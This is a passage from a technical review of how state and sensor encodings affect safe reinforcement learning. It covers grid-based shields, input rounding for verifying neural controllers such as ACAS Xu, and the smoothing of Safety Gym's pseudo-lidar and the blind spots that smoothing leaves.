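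The real robot doesn't need the extra distance, because it can brake to a stop within a metre whatever the grid. The calculation adds that distance because, at every step, it discards the robot's position within the cell and uses the worst case instead. These errors can add up over many steps, whereas using the same bins only for the robot's observations makes it brake at most one bin too early.

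### Coordinates that follow the motion

The shape of the cells matters as well as their size. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an oscillator, a point that moves in a circle around a round obstacle centred at the origin. The point's only action is to continue, and if it starts outside the obstacle it never hits it, because its distance from the origin never changes.

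The researchers first divided the plane into sixteen square cells. The cells that overlap the obstacle are unsafe from the start. Some states in the neighbouring cells move into the unsafe cells within one step, so the procedure removes the neighbouring cells too, and then their neighbours. It eventually removes all sixteen cells, although most of the plane is safe.

The researchers then described the same point by its angle and radius. In these polar coordinates, the obstacle is everything below a certain radius, and the point moves parallel to the edges of the cells. No state outside the removed cells enters them, so the procedure stops after the first step. They note that a finer square grid might also have worked here, because they check for collisions only once per step.

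To compute a shield in new coordinates, the method maps each cell back to the original states, moves those states forward one step, and maps the results into the new coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is also safe in the original coordinates. This holds even if the new coordinates merge some states, because the calculation considers all the merged states, though this may make the shield more cautious.

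They tested the method on three control tasks:

| Task | Coordinates | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Horizontal and vertical position | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s |
| Satellite | Angle and radius | 27,300 | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Height and velocity | 520,000 | 19 min |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 650 | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | Angle and angular velocity | 900 | 0.51 s |
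| Cart-pole | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 400 | 0.24 s |

The satellite is an oscillator that can also move inwards or outwards by 1% of its radius at each step. It must avoid several round obstacles and stay within two units of the centre. Even with 176,400 cells, the square-grid shield wrongly forbade a large area around the central obstacle, while the polar shield followed that obstacle closely. The improvement was smaller than for the plain oscillator because the other obstacles don't line up with the polar grid. Each of them has a tail-shaped region behind it where the satellite can no longer continue straight ahead, and these tails still need fairly small cells.

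In the second task, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing. The ball loses a random amount of energy at each bounce, and the agent can hit it downwards only when it is at least 4 m above the ground. Between bounces and hits, the ball's mechanical energy per kilogram, gh + v²/2 at height h and velocity v, stays constant. Using energy as a coordinate therefore works like using the radius in the oscillator.

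Energy alone doesn't determine whether the ball is high enough to hit. Adding the velocity solves this, since energy and velocity together determine the height. Adding the height instead makes the procedure remove every cell. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, so the encoding merges two states with different futures.

The third task is cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant, so they estimated suitable coordinates from a rough shield. They ran the procedure on a grid of 20 × 20 cells, where it removes everything if completed, and stopped it after three steps. The partial result showed roughly how the boundaries curve. They fitted a cubic curve p(θ) midway between the upper and lower boundaries, where θ is the pole's angle, and replaced the angular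 velocity ω with ω − p(θ). This flattened the boundaries enough for a grid of 400 cells to work.

The ratios in the table are approximate. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the two shields for each task looked similar, and each shield in a pair allows some things that the other blocks. The proof of safety applies to the exact procedure, but their software tests only a sample of the states in each cell, so it can miss a transition that the exact procedure would find.

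### Better shields did not make learning easier

Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents in both sets of coordinates, with each of the two shields and without a shield. The learning program they used represents an agent's policy with rectangles, so one might have expected coordinates that straighten the boundaries to help it too.

The shields computed in the new coordinates improved the results. In the satellite task, the agent earns a reward for reaching targets that appear at random. An agent trained in the original coordinates scored 1.50 with the polar shield, 1.12 without a shield, and 0.79 with the square-grid shield. The square-grid shield forbids more of the space near the centre, which may explain why the agent scored lower with it than with no shield. In the bouncing-ball task, where the aim is to hit the ball as rarely as possible, the cost was 36.6 with the energy shield and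 37.6 with the original one.

Training in the new coordinates did not help in these two tasks. With the better shield, the satellite's score fell from 1.50 to 1.18 and the ball's cost rose from 36.6 to 39.1. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that the transformation did not help learning itself. Cart-pole agents did slightly better in the new coordinates, with no penalties, compared with 0.019 or less in the original coordinates. The researchers report one score for each combination and no measure of the spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

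One possible explanation is that the coordinates suit the safety constraint but not the reward. The satellite's targets are discs scattered around the plane, and polar coordinates don't make them easier to reach. An encoding that gives a simple safety boundary may therefore make the rest of the task harder. An agent doesn't have to use the same encoding as its shield, and the best results in the satellite and ball tasks came from using different encodings for the two.

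### Many cells to compute a boundary, few to store it

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes grid shields automatically. The user supplies a model of the system, a safety rule, and the range and number of bins for each variable. The tool takes evenly spaced sample states from each cell, simulates every action from each sample, and records which cells the simulations reach.

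For the bouncing ball, the tool used 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds. It took another 53 seconds to merge neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger rectangles, leaving 2,972 regions. The merged shield permits exactly the same actions, so far fewer regions can describe the boundary. The calculation needed small cells to limit the error that builds up as it runs. With coarser grids, the shield became more restrictive or left no safe action. In the energy coordinates, the tool needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and merging reduced the shield to 79 regions.

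The tool can also make the opposite error, because sampling can miss a dangerous transition and the shield then permits an action it should forbid. Brorholt and colleagues therefore test each finished shield in simulation. They trained an agent under the bouncing-ball shield to use few hits, and the ball never stopped in 10,000 runs of 120 seconds. This puts the chance of failure in a run below about 0.05%, with 99% confidence. An agent trained the same way without a shield never hit the ball and failed every time.

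Users can leave variables out of the grid to save computing time. The researchers warn that this can make the shield unsafe if an omitted variable affects what happens next, because the tool gives that variable a single fixed value. In the braking task, for example, leaving out the speed and fixing it at 1 m/s would produce a shield that brakes too late at 2 m/s.

### Rounding the inputs of a neural network

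Bins also make a neural network much easier to check. A network that receives exact measurements has far too many possible inputs to test them all. But if each measurement is first rounded to one of a limited number of values, the network amounts to a finite table, which a program can fill in by running the network once for each entry.

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) applies this idea during training. The network receives only the cell that the state is in, so a model checker (a program that examines every possible sequence of states in a finite system) can test the trained agent. In experiments on four classic control tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents trained on exact states.

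The remaining difficulty is choosing the size of the cells. Trainify, a later framework, starts with large cells, trains the agent and checks it. If the check fails, Trainify splits the cells where the problem occurred and trains the agent again. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) compares this approach with a newer method that combines training with direct analysis of the network. The newer method needed fewer training steps on most tasks. However, checking should be faster in Trainify because it only runs the network and doesn't analyse what happens inside it.

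Rounding can also help check a network that was trained on exact inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied an early version of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table, then compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Once a second, one of the networks recommends either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The safety rule is that two aircraft at the same altitude must never come within 500 feet of each other.

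Bak and Tran added a rounding step in front of the networks and worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide the collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the advice would lead to the collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no states remain, that set of collisions can't happen. If the aircraft can be traced back to more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it can.

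Rounding affects only the networks' inputs. The calculation tracks the aircraft's exact positions, so it does not accumulate errors as the grid shields do, and its answer is exact for the system with rounding. Although the networks take distance and angle as inputs, Bak and Tran rounded the horizontal positions because the equations of motion are linear in those. In the oscillator task, by contrast, polar coordinates were a better choice than horizontal and vertical ones.

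The analysis assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow the advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. Even with these favorable assumptions, it found collisions within a minute, using cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. A collision in the rounded system doesn't prove that the original networks fail, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with exact inputs, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the advice turned it back.

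Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. The researchers therefore restricted the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the cell widths for position and speed. They then proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and after further refinement they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

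Random testing would probably have missed that collision. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft began at different altitudes, and in the collisions they found, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second.

Rounding also meant that verification needed much less computing. An earlier method took 227 processor-hours to verify a simpler version of the system at one fixed speed for each aircraft, mostly because it had to analyse the networks themselves. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran verified the larger networks with rounded inputs in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours.

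The proofs apply only to the system with the rounding step. Without it, a network may give different advice at different points in a cell, and the analysis tested only one point in each. A designer who wants the guarantee has to keep the rounding in the finished aircraft. Bak and Tran expect rounding to reduce the controller's performance slightly in most cases, but suggest that it could be attractive for certification because it makes verification easier.

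## Why did Safety Gym smooth its obstacle sensors?

Ray and colleagues smoothed Safety Gym's obstacle sensors because the readings of binned sensors jump when an object crosses from one bin to the next. They wanted "small changes in state [to] cause small changes in observation", reasoning that neural networks learn more easily from inputs that change gradually. They kept the bins but made each object's signal fade gradually from one bin into the next. They encoded angles as sines and cosines for the same reason. They present this as a design choice, not as the result of an experiment.

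In Safety Gym, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorize a route and has to rely on its sensors. The simplest dangers are hazards, which are circles on the floor. A hazard doesn't block the robot, but every step inside one has a cost of 1. Other tasks add fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects.

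### Tracing rays or looking up positions

Safety Gym can compute its obstacle readings in two ways. One of them, natural lidar, imitates a laser scanner. As implemented in *engine.py*, the file that builds the simulations, it sends out thin rays from the robot at evenly spaced angles. Each ray's reading is 0 if the ray hits nothing, and otherwise e^(−d), where d is the distance to the first surface it hits.

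Thin rays also make sensor readings jump. Suppose a robot has 16 rays, 22.5° apart, and a hazard with a radius of 0.2 m is centred 1 m away. As the robot turns, a ray reads 0 until it touches the edge of the hazard, and then its reading jumps to about 0.38. If the hazard's centre is more than 1.03 m away, the hazard can fit between two rays, where the robot doesn't detect it.

Safety Gym computes its pseudo-lidar readings from the positions of objects, without casting rays. For each object of a given kind, it calculates the direction and distance from the robot and writes a number into the bin for that direction. Hazards, vases and goals each have their own set of bins. A real robot doesn't have a list of object positions, so it would need a separate system to detect and locate the objects.

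Ray and colleagues made pseudo-lidar the default because they found it "better-behaved for some object types".

### From a position to sixteen numbers

Plain bins would violate the designers' principle because a small movement can shift an object from one bin to the next. The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page, explains that each bin therefore passes a small signal to its neighbours.

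The source code of OmniSafe (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, contains the full calculation. It uses 16 bins of 22.5° each and a range of 3 m. For an object at distance r and bearing θ, measured from straight ahead, the steps are:

1. Divide θ by 22.5°. The whole part of the result is the bin number, k. The remainder, a, lies between 0 and 1 and gives the object's position within the bin.
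2. Calculate the signal strength, s = (3 − r)/3, or 0 if the object is more than 3 m away. The strength is 1 at the robot's centre and falls steadily to 0 at 3 m.
3. Write s into bin k, a·s into the next bin and (1 − a)·s into the previous bin.
4. Repeat for every object of the same kind. If two objects write to the same bin, keep the larger value.

The table shows the readings for a single object 1.5 m away, with a strength of 0.5, as it crosses the edge between bins 0 and 1.

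| Bearing | Bin 15 | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.056 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 22.4° | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 25° | 0 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.056 |

The shared signal prevents a jump at 22.5°, where bin 0 would otherwise drop from 0.5 to 0 and bin 1 would rise from 0 to 0.5.

This smoothing keeps the readings continuous at every edge between bins. Just before the object crosses from bin k to bin k + 1, a is almost 1, so both bins read about s and bin k − 1 reads about 0. Just after it crosses, a is almost 0, so bin k + 1 reads s, bin k reads (1 − a)·s, which is about s, and bin k + 2 reads about 0.

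With several objects, each bin holds the largest of their signals, which is continuous because each signal is. The reading also doesn't jump at the sensor's maximum range, because the signal fades to 0 there.

One jump remains, at the exact centre of an object, where the bearing is undefined. A robot can reach the centre of a hazard because hazards don't block its path. If it drives straight over the centre, bins 0 and 15 drop from almost 1 to 0, and bins 7 and 8 rise from 0 to almost 1. By then the robot is 0.2 m inside the hazard, so this jump may affect how it leaves but not how it avoids entering.

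### The shared signal also shows direction

Sharing the signal also gives the agent information that plain bins lose. Suppose the robot is driving straight ahead and a hazard is centred 1 m away. If the hazard's bearing is 5°, the robot will pass 0.09 m from its centre and enter it, whereas at 20° the robot will pass 0.34 m from the centre and miss it. Plain bins would give the same reading in both cases, with 0.667 in bin 0 and zero in the rest.

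With sharing, the first hazard adds 0.15 to bin 1 and 0.52 to bin 15, and the second adds 0.59 to bin 1 and 0.07 to bin 15. If only one object is in range and the readings contain no noise, the agent can recover the object's exact position. The largest reading gives the distance, and the ratio between that reading and the next bin's gives the bearing. The documentation describes sharing only as a way to "weakly localize" an object within its bin.

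Smoothing Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar removes the jumps in its readings and also separates states that plain bins would merge. If a test found fewer violations with smoothed than with unsmoothed pseudo-lidar, the reason could therefore be either the gradual change in readings or the extra information about direction.

### A weak signal at the edge of a hazard

A continuous sensor reading can still change very little at the edge of a hazard. In OmniSafe's code a hazard has a radius of 0.2 m, and the cost is 1 when the robot's centre is within that distance of the hazard's centre. (The default in *engine.py* is 0.3 m, but users can change it.) If the robot moves from 0.25 m to 0.15 m from the hazard's centre, the cost goes from 0 to 1, but the reading in the main bin only goes from 0.917 to 0.950.

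The main bin therefore changes by only a third per metre, and the neighbouring bins change by less. Counting all three, a critic that has to output 0 at 0.25 m and 1 at 0.15 m needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 21 to 25, depending on where the hazard lies within its bin. If the observation were the distance in metres, as in the earlier wall example, a constant of 10 would be enough.

The largest of the 16 hazard lidar readings always belongs to the nearest hazard, so the robot is inside a hazard exactly when that reading is 0.933 or more. This rule is easy to program, but a network has to learn it from examples, which means learning to treat 0.92 and 0.95 very differently. Ray and colleagues also found that some of the robot's other sensors sometimes produced large values, and they suggest that shifting and scaling the observations may help. Rescaling the lidar readings in the same way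 would increase the differences between them.

Sideways motion has a much larger effect. If the robot moves sideways relative to an object, the bearing changes by the distance moved divided by r. The readings in the two neighbouring bins then change, one up and one down, at a rate of

(8/π) · (1/r − 1/3) per metre.

The reading changes at a rate of 0.4 per metre for an object 2 m away, 1.7 at 1 m, and 11.9 at the edge of a hazard. The rate is about 250 per metre at 1 cm from the centre, and it grows without limit closer in. The reading therefore has no Lipschitz constant, although it is continuous everywhere except at the centre.

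At the edge of a hazard, the observation changes most when the robot moves along the edge or turns, neither of which brings it closer to the hazard. A sideways step of 1 cm changes each neighbouring bin by about 0.12, while a 1 cm step towards the centre changes the main bin by 0.003. Turning on the spot by one degree changes the neighbouring bins by 0.04, more than the main bin changes when the robot moves 10 cm across the edge. The agent has to learn to disregard the large changes caused by sideways movement and turning when it judges whether it is inside the hazard.

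*engine.py* also includes an exponential formula, e^(−αr), which would increase the contrast near the hazard. It is used when the user sets no maximum range. With the default α = 1, moving from 0.25 m to 0.15 m raises the reading by 0.082, about two and a half times as much as with the linear formula. Contrast at the edge of the hazard is greatest at α = 5, where it is 1.8 per metre, but the reading for a hazard 1 m away is then only 0.007. That would make α = 5 a poor choice for a fast robot, whose safety boundary lies well outside the hazard. The linear formula has the same weak contrast at every distance, so it suits slow and fast robots equally.

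### Hazards that hide other hazards

Each bin keeps only its largest value, so a near hazard can hide a farther one. A comment in OmniSafe's code lists this hiding among the encoding's "desirable properties", along with a fixed number of inputs however many objects there are. Keeping only the largest value is often harmless because the nearest hazard is usually the most urgent, but it can make a blocked route look open.

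Suppose the robot faces a 0.38 m gap between two hazards, each centred 2 m away, one 11.25° to the left and the other 11.25° to the right. A third hazard, centred 2.1 m straight ahead, blocks the gap. The left hazard produces a value of 0.333 in bin 0, and the right hazard produces the same value in bin 15. The third hazard lies exactly on the edge between these bins and would produce 0.300 in each. The program discards both of these smaller values, so the robot's observation is the same with or without the third hazard.

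Driving forward doesn't reveal the third hazard immediately. Until the robot has moved about a metre, the two outer hazards stay in the same bins and remain closer than the third. They then move into the next bins, but they still share most of their signal with bins 0 and 15. The third hazard first affects the reading when its centre is about 1.05 m away and its edge about 0.85 m away. The braking robot from earlier sections needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, so at that speed it couldn't stop in time.

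As with other merged states, the agent can stay safe by slowing down before every such gap, including the open ones. Memory helps only if the agent saw the third hazard earlier from another angle.

Pseudo-lidar also hides an object's shape, because the program uses only the position of the object's centre. This makes no difference for round hazards, which are all the same size. But a vase in *engine.py* is a box 0.2 m wide that the program places at a random angle. Its sides are 0.10 m from its centre and its corners are 0.14 m away. The readings don't show whether the robot is approaching a side or a corner, so to avoid touching the vase it always has to leave enough room for a corner.

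### Coordinates for agents that predict

Some later researchers replaced the lidar readings with coordinates. Liu, Zhou and colleagues made this change in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020), where the agent plans ahead with a learned model:

1. Several neural networks learn to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
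2. A separate classifier, built from decision trees, learns to predict whether an observation means that the robot is violating the constraint.
3. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the learned model. At each predicted step, it counts a violation if any of the networks leads to one.
4. It discards the sequences that it expects to be unsafe, improves the best of the rest, and carries out only the first action. Then it plans again.

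This kind of agent has to predict its own sensor readings, and Liu and colleagues note that even a small prediction error can greatly affect the controller. They gave the model the relative coordinates of objects instead of lidar.

The pseudo-lidar formula suggests why coordinates are easier to predict. If the robot drives forward 10 cm without turning, the forward coordinate of every stationary object falls by 0.1 m and the sideways coordinate stays the same. But the change in a lidar reading depends on the object's distance, its position within the bin and which other objects are nearby. Hidden objects make lidar readings even harder to predict. In the three-hazard example, the third hazard eventually appears without any sign of it in the earlier readings, so no model could have predicted it from the current reading alone, however much data it had.

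OmniSafe made the same choice for agents that learn a model. By default, its environment for these agents provides the positions of the goal and every hazard relative to the robot, with lidar turned off. In these coordinates, contrast across the edge of a hazard is 1 per metre, three times that of the main lidar bin. No hazard hides another, and a hazard's coordinates pass smoothly through zero as the robot crosses its centre.

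Coordinates have disadvantages too. The number of inputs depends on the number of hazards, so an agent trained with eight hazards can't be used with nine unless someone changes its network. Each hazard also has a numbered place in the list, so swapping two identical hazards changes the observation even though the situation is the same. The agent has to learn that the order doesn't matter.

The edge of a hazard may also be harder for some models to represent in coordinates. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time. With pseudo-lidar, it can detect a violation by checking whether any bin is 0.933 or more, which takes one split per bin. With coordinates, the edge is a circle, and the tree needs many splits to approximate it in steps. Coordinates make motion easier to predict, but they may make the unsafe set harder to learn, at least for this type of classifier. Liu and colleagues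 could use a learned classifier for either encoding, but OmniSafe avoids the problem by using the exact formula to calculate the cost from the coordinates.

OmniSafe's code also offers a graded cost, equal to 10 × (0.2 − r) inside a hazard, where r is the distance from the hazard's centre. It rises from 0 at the edge to 2 at the centre. Because it starts at the edge, rather than outside the hazard like the ramp in the previous section, it is lower than the indicator cost over the outer three quarters of the hazard's area. An agent can therefore meet a limit on the graded cost and still exceed the same limit on the indicator cost.

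### More rays for a stricter limit

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) returned to natural lidar because they had a stricter safety requirement. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, they aimed for no more than one violation in 2,000 steps, which is one-fiftieth of the rate that Ray and colleagues allowed (25 violations in 1,000 steps).

Yu and colleagues' agent has two policies. One proposes an action to maximize reward, and the other, the safety editor, uses a safety critic to adjust that action and prevent future violations. They used natural lidar with 64 bins, which they judged necessary for their strict safety limit. Their main comparisons vary the policies and the training objective, so they don't show how many violations the sensor prevented.

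The geometry makes their judgement plausible. With 64 rays, the angle between neighbouring rays is 5.6°, so a hazard of radius 0.2 m can fit between two rays only if it is more than 4 m away. In the three-hazard example, the ray pointing straight ahead passes through the gap and hits the third hazard, while three rays hit each of the outer ones. Half a metre from a vase, the rays are about 5 cm apart, so several hit it and give some information about its shape.

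Adding rays does not remove the jumps, because each ray's reading still changes suddenly when the ray meets or leaves the edge of an object. Yu and colleagues therefore traded some of the smoothness that Safety Gym's designers wanted for a more detailed view. This trade makes sense if missing information causes more violations than jumps do, but their results do not show whether it does. They also changed the type of lidar and the number of bins at the same time, so pseudo-lidar with 64 bins might have worked just as well. With narrower bins, one hazard would have hidden another less often.

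### A sensor that looked over the hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which updates and extends Safety Gym, reports that the original natural lidar fails to detect low-lying objects. Anyone who switches Safety Gym to natural lidar should therefore check that it detects the hazards.

The dimensions in *engine.py* suggest that hazards are among these objects. Each hazard is a disc that extends from 1 cm to 3 cm above the floor, and the rays leave the robot's body horizontally. If they start more than 3 cm up, they pass over every hazard. The goal is a cylinder that reaches 31 cm, so the rays can still hit it. An agent with this sensor could then detect the goal but not the hazards. Pseudo-lidar doesn't have this problem because it ignores height. This may be part of what Ray and colleagues meant when they called it better-behaved for some objects.

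A fault like this could easily distort a comparison between the two sensors. If agents with natural lidar entered more hazards, it could be because they never detected the hazards rather than because their readings jumped. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation page warns that natural lidar makes the tasks "significantly more difficult", but gives no figures or explanation.

According to the same page, natural lidar now returns the distance to an object, or −1 if it detects nothing. When a ray moves off an object, this creates a larger jump than the original formula did, such as from 2 to −1 for an object 2 m away. The order is also awkward, because −1 is closer to 0, the value for an object touching the sensor, than to the value for a distant object. The original formula avoided this because it gave values close to 0 for both distant objects and empty directions.

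The page also gives the pseudo-lidar reading as the distance divided by the maximum distance, which rises as an object moves away, whereas in OmniSafe's code the reading falls. The printed formula is probably a mistake, because with it an object at the robot's centre would read 0, the same as an empty bin. The code is therefore the better reference for rebuilding the sensor.

### An experiment that needs one switch

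Comparing results from different papers can't show how much the smoothing helps, because the learning method also has a large effect. Ji and colleagues trained eight methods designed to limit safety violations on a task where Point, a simple robot that can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Every method used the same Safety-Gymnasium sensors, which give 16 lidar readings for each kind of object, with a range of 3 m. The limit was 25 violations per episode, but the average ranged from 18 with one method to 38 with another. A difference of that size between two papers with different sensors could therefore come from the learning methods alone.

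A direct test would be simple to run. The lidar_alias setting in *engine.py* controls whether bins share their signal. Researchers could train the same agent with the setting on and off, using several random starts for each, and count the violations. They could add a third version, with plain bins and the exact bearing of the nearest hazard as a separate input, to separate the effect of smoothness from that of the extra information about direction. A comment in *engine.py* lists a similar comparison, for the sine and cosine encoding of joint angles, as still to be done.

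## How smooth should an observation be?

An observation should be smooth enough that a small error in the state cannot turn a safe reading into an unsafe one. It should also be steep enough near the safety boundary for a network to learn where the boundary lies. Both requirements follow from short derivations. How steep it must be depends on how neural networks learn, which researchers dispute.

### What smoothness protects against

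Suppose the agent uses a safety score, which works like a safety critic except that higher values mean safer. The encoding φ has Lipschitz constant L and the score C has constant K. If the agent's observation belongs to a state s′ that is a distance δ from the true state s, then

|C(φ(s)) − C(φ(s′))| ≤ K · |φ(s) − φ(s′)| ≤ K · L · δ.

A state whose score is more than KLδ above the threshold therefore stays above it despite the error.

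Suppose a distance reading has a slope of 1/3 per metre and the score has K = 10. If the robot moves at 1 m/s and its reading is 0.05 seconds old, δ is 5 cm and the score can be off by at most 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, the delay alone can't push a score above 0.67 below the threshold. The bound shows that a small error won't reverse such a score, but the score may have been wrong in the first place.

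### Why a score can be too smooth

Suppose the score should be 0 where a crash is unavoidable and 1 where the robot can safely continue. If the score is 0 at s₀ and 1 at s₁, the same inequality gives 1 ≤ K · L · |s₀ − s₁|, so the two states must be at least 1/(KL) apart. In the example, this minimum distance is 0.3 m. At 1 m/s the safety boundary is 0.25 m from the wall, so a score that is 0 there can't reach 1 until the robot is 0.55 m from the wall.

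Even with this band, the contour C = k can run exactly along the true boundary, but a shallow slope makes the contour easy to displace. If the trained score is 0.1 too high throughout the band, the contour moves by at least 0.1/(KL), which is 3 cm here, and by more where the score is flatter.

Raising K to 100 would narrow the band to 3 cm, so the 5 cm error from the delayed reading could change the score all the way from 0 to 1. Making the band much narrower than the errors in the state has little benefit.

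### A limit on both sides

An encoding therefore needs a lower bound on its contrast as well as an upper bound on how fast it changes. A function that has both is called bi-Lipschitz:

m · |s − s′| ≤ |φ(s) − φ(s′)| ≤ L · |s − s′| for all s and s′, with m > 0.

The upper bound rules out jumps. The lower bound rules out merged states and guarantees a contrast of at least m in every direction. It also limits how steep the score has to be. If the ideal score g changes by at most G per unit of state, then

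|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ G · |s − s′| ≤ (G/m) · |φ(s) − φ(s′)|,

so a score that reads only the encoding can reproduce g exactly with K = G/m.

Multiplying every observation by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10, so the ratio L/m is a more useful measure of an encoding than either number alone. When the ratio is large, some changes of state affect the observation much more than others, as sideways movement does at the edge of a Safety Gym hazard.

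The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The single-bit encoding described earlier violates both inequalities and still reproduces the safety boundary exactly. Safety depends on the contrast between states on opposite sides of the boundary.

### Moving resolution towards the boundary

A designer can raise the contrast near the boundary by rescaling a measurement. The table lists the contrast per metre for three encodings of the braking robot's distance x from the wall. The sensor has a range of 10 m, and all three encodings give values between 0 and 1.

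| Distance | Linear, x/10 | Logarithmic, ln(1 + x)/ln 11 | Clipped, min(x, 2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m (boundary at 1 m/s) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 m (boundary at 2 m/s) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 8 m | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

With the linear encoding, nine tenths of the output range covers distances beyond 1 m, where the robot never needs to brake. The logarithmic encoding has more contrast than the linear one up to 3.2 m and less beyond that. The lower contrast at long range has little effect on braking, but it may matter when the robot has to choose between distant routes.

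Clipping encodes all distances beyond 2 m as the same value. That is harmless for a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s. With a motor that reaches 4 m/s, the robot needs 4 m to stop from top speed, but the observation doesn't change until only 2 m are left. To be safe, the robot would have to stay below 2.8 m/s, even in an empty hall.

The two ship studies by Meyer and colleagues used different scales. Both turned distance into closeness, which is 0 when no obstacle is in range and 1 at contact, so the reading doesn't jump when an obstacle is first detected. In 2019, Meyer and colleagues used the linear formula 1 − d/150 for a range of 150 m. For the later study with moving ships, Meyer and colleagues extended the range to 1,500 m and switched to

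c(d) = 1 − log(d + 1)/log(1501).

Moving from 100 m to 10 m away raises this closeness by 0.30, while moving from 600 m to 510 m away raises it by only 0.02. A linear formula would give 0.06 in both cases. They justified the choice by intuition and did not compare the two formulas.

Any fixed scale has its best resolution at fixed distances, but the safety boundary moves outwards as the robot speeds up. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a simulated racing car that observes an overhead image of the track. The image always has 128 × 128 pixels, but it covers more ground at higher speeds. With a safety filter using these images, the car had no collisions in 50 trials on either familiar or new tracks. Without the filter, it collided in about half of them. The researchers didn't test a fixed-scale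 image, so the trials don't show how much the scaling contributed.

For the braking robot, the equivalent would be to divide the distance by the stopping distance, v²/4, which puts the boundary at 1 at every speed. The contrast at the boundary is 1 per metre at 2 m/s and 4 per metre at 1 m/s. It grows without limit as the robot slows to a standstill, so the designer would need to cap the value.

### A test with the same information in every encoding

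In *IPAPRec*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much rescaling matters. They trained simulated robots to reach targets using lidar, and changed only how the program processed the readings. It used the raw distances, divided them by the sensor's range, or applied a reciprocal function 1/(y − β), where training also adjusts β. They also tried a version of the reciprocal scaled to a maximum of 1. All these functions can be inverted, so every agent received the same information.

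With a 30 m sensor and a shortest possible reading of 0.2 m, distances under 1 m take up less than 3% of the linear range, but about 80% of the range of the reciprocal function with β = 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained each combination five times and tested the agents in three unfamiliar rooms: one empty, one like an office and one crowded. The table gives the average of the best success rates (%) the agents reached during training.

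| Network and sensor range | Raw | Divided by range | Reciprocal | Scaled reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 30 m | 58.8 | 36.5 | 88.7 | 83.5 |
| Fully connected with dropout, 30 m | 76.3 | 37.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| Fully connected, 5.6 m | 71.3 | 70.3 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Convolutional, 5.6 m | 42.5 | 65.9 | 75.1 | 91.6 |
| Average | 62.2 | 52.6 | 87.2 | 90.3 |

These differences are large for encodings that carry the same information. But a failure in this test could be either a collision or a time-out. In the empty room, agents with raw readings took long detours and sometimes circled the target. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training rooms, which were too crowded to produce many long readings, so open spaces looked unfamiliar. Part of the benefit is therefore unrelated to the safety boundary.

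In one further comparison that is relevant to the boundary, robots faced two similar gaps, one just wide enough to pass through and the other too narrow. The agent with raw readings drove at both and crashed in the narrow one, while the agent with reciprocal readings went around it. The comparison covers only one pair of scenes, but the crash is the kind of error that low contrast at close range should cause.

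Later papers also use this idea. *Beyond Visibility Limits* (2025) magnifies short distances with the same reciprocal function, and *Distributed Multi-Robot Obstacle Avoidance via Logarithmic Map-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) represents nearby obstacles at a higher resolution than distant ones.

### Normalization can move the boundary

Dividing readings by the sensor's range is a common form of input normalization. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it cut the success rate sharply with the 30 m sensor but not with the 5.6 m one. Lower contrast would explain this, since dividing by 30 shrinks the differences between short distances much more than dividing by 5.6. But the rooms and networks also differed, so this explanation is an inference.

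Another common method subtracts the average of all past readings and divides by their standard deviation. The contrast then depends on where the robot has been. If its readings average 4 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, the contrast is 1/3 per metre, and the boundary at 0.25 m becomes an input of −1.25.

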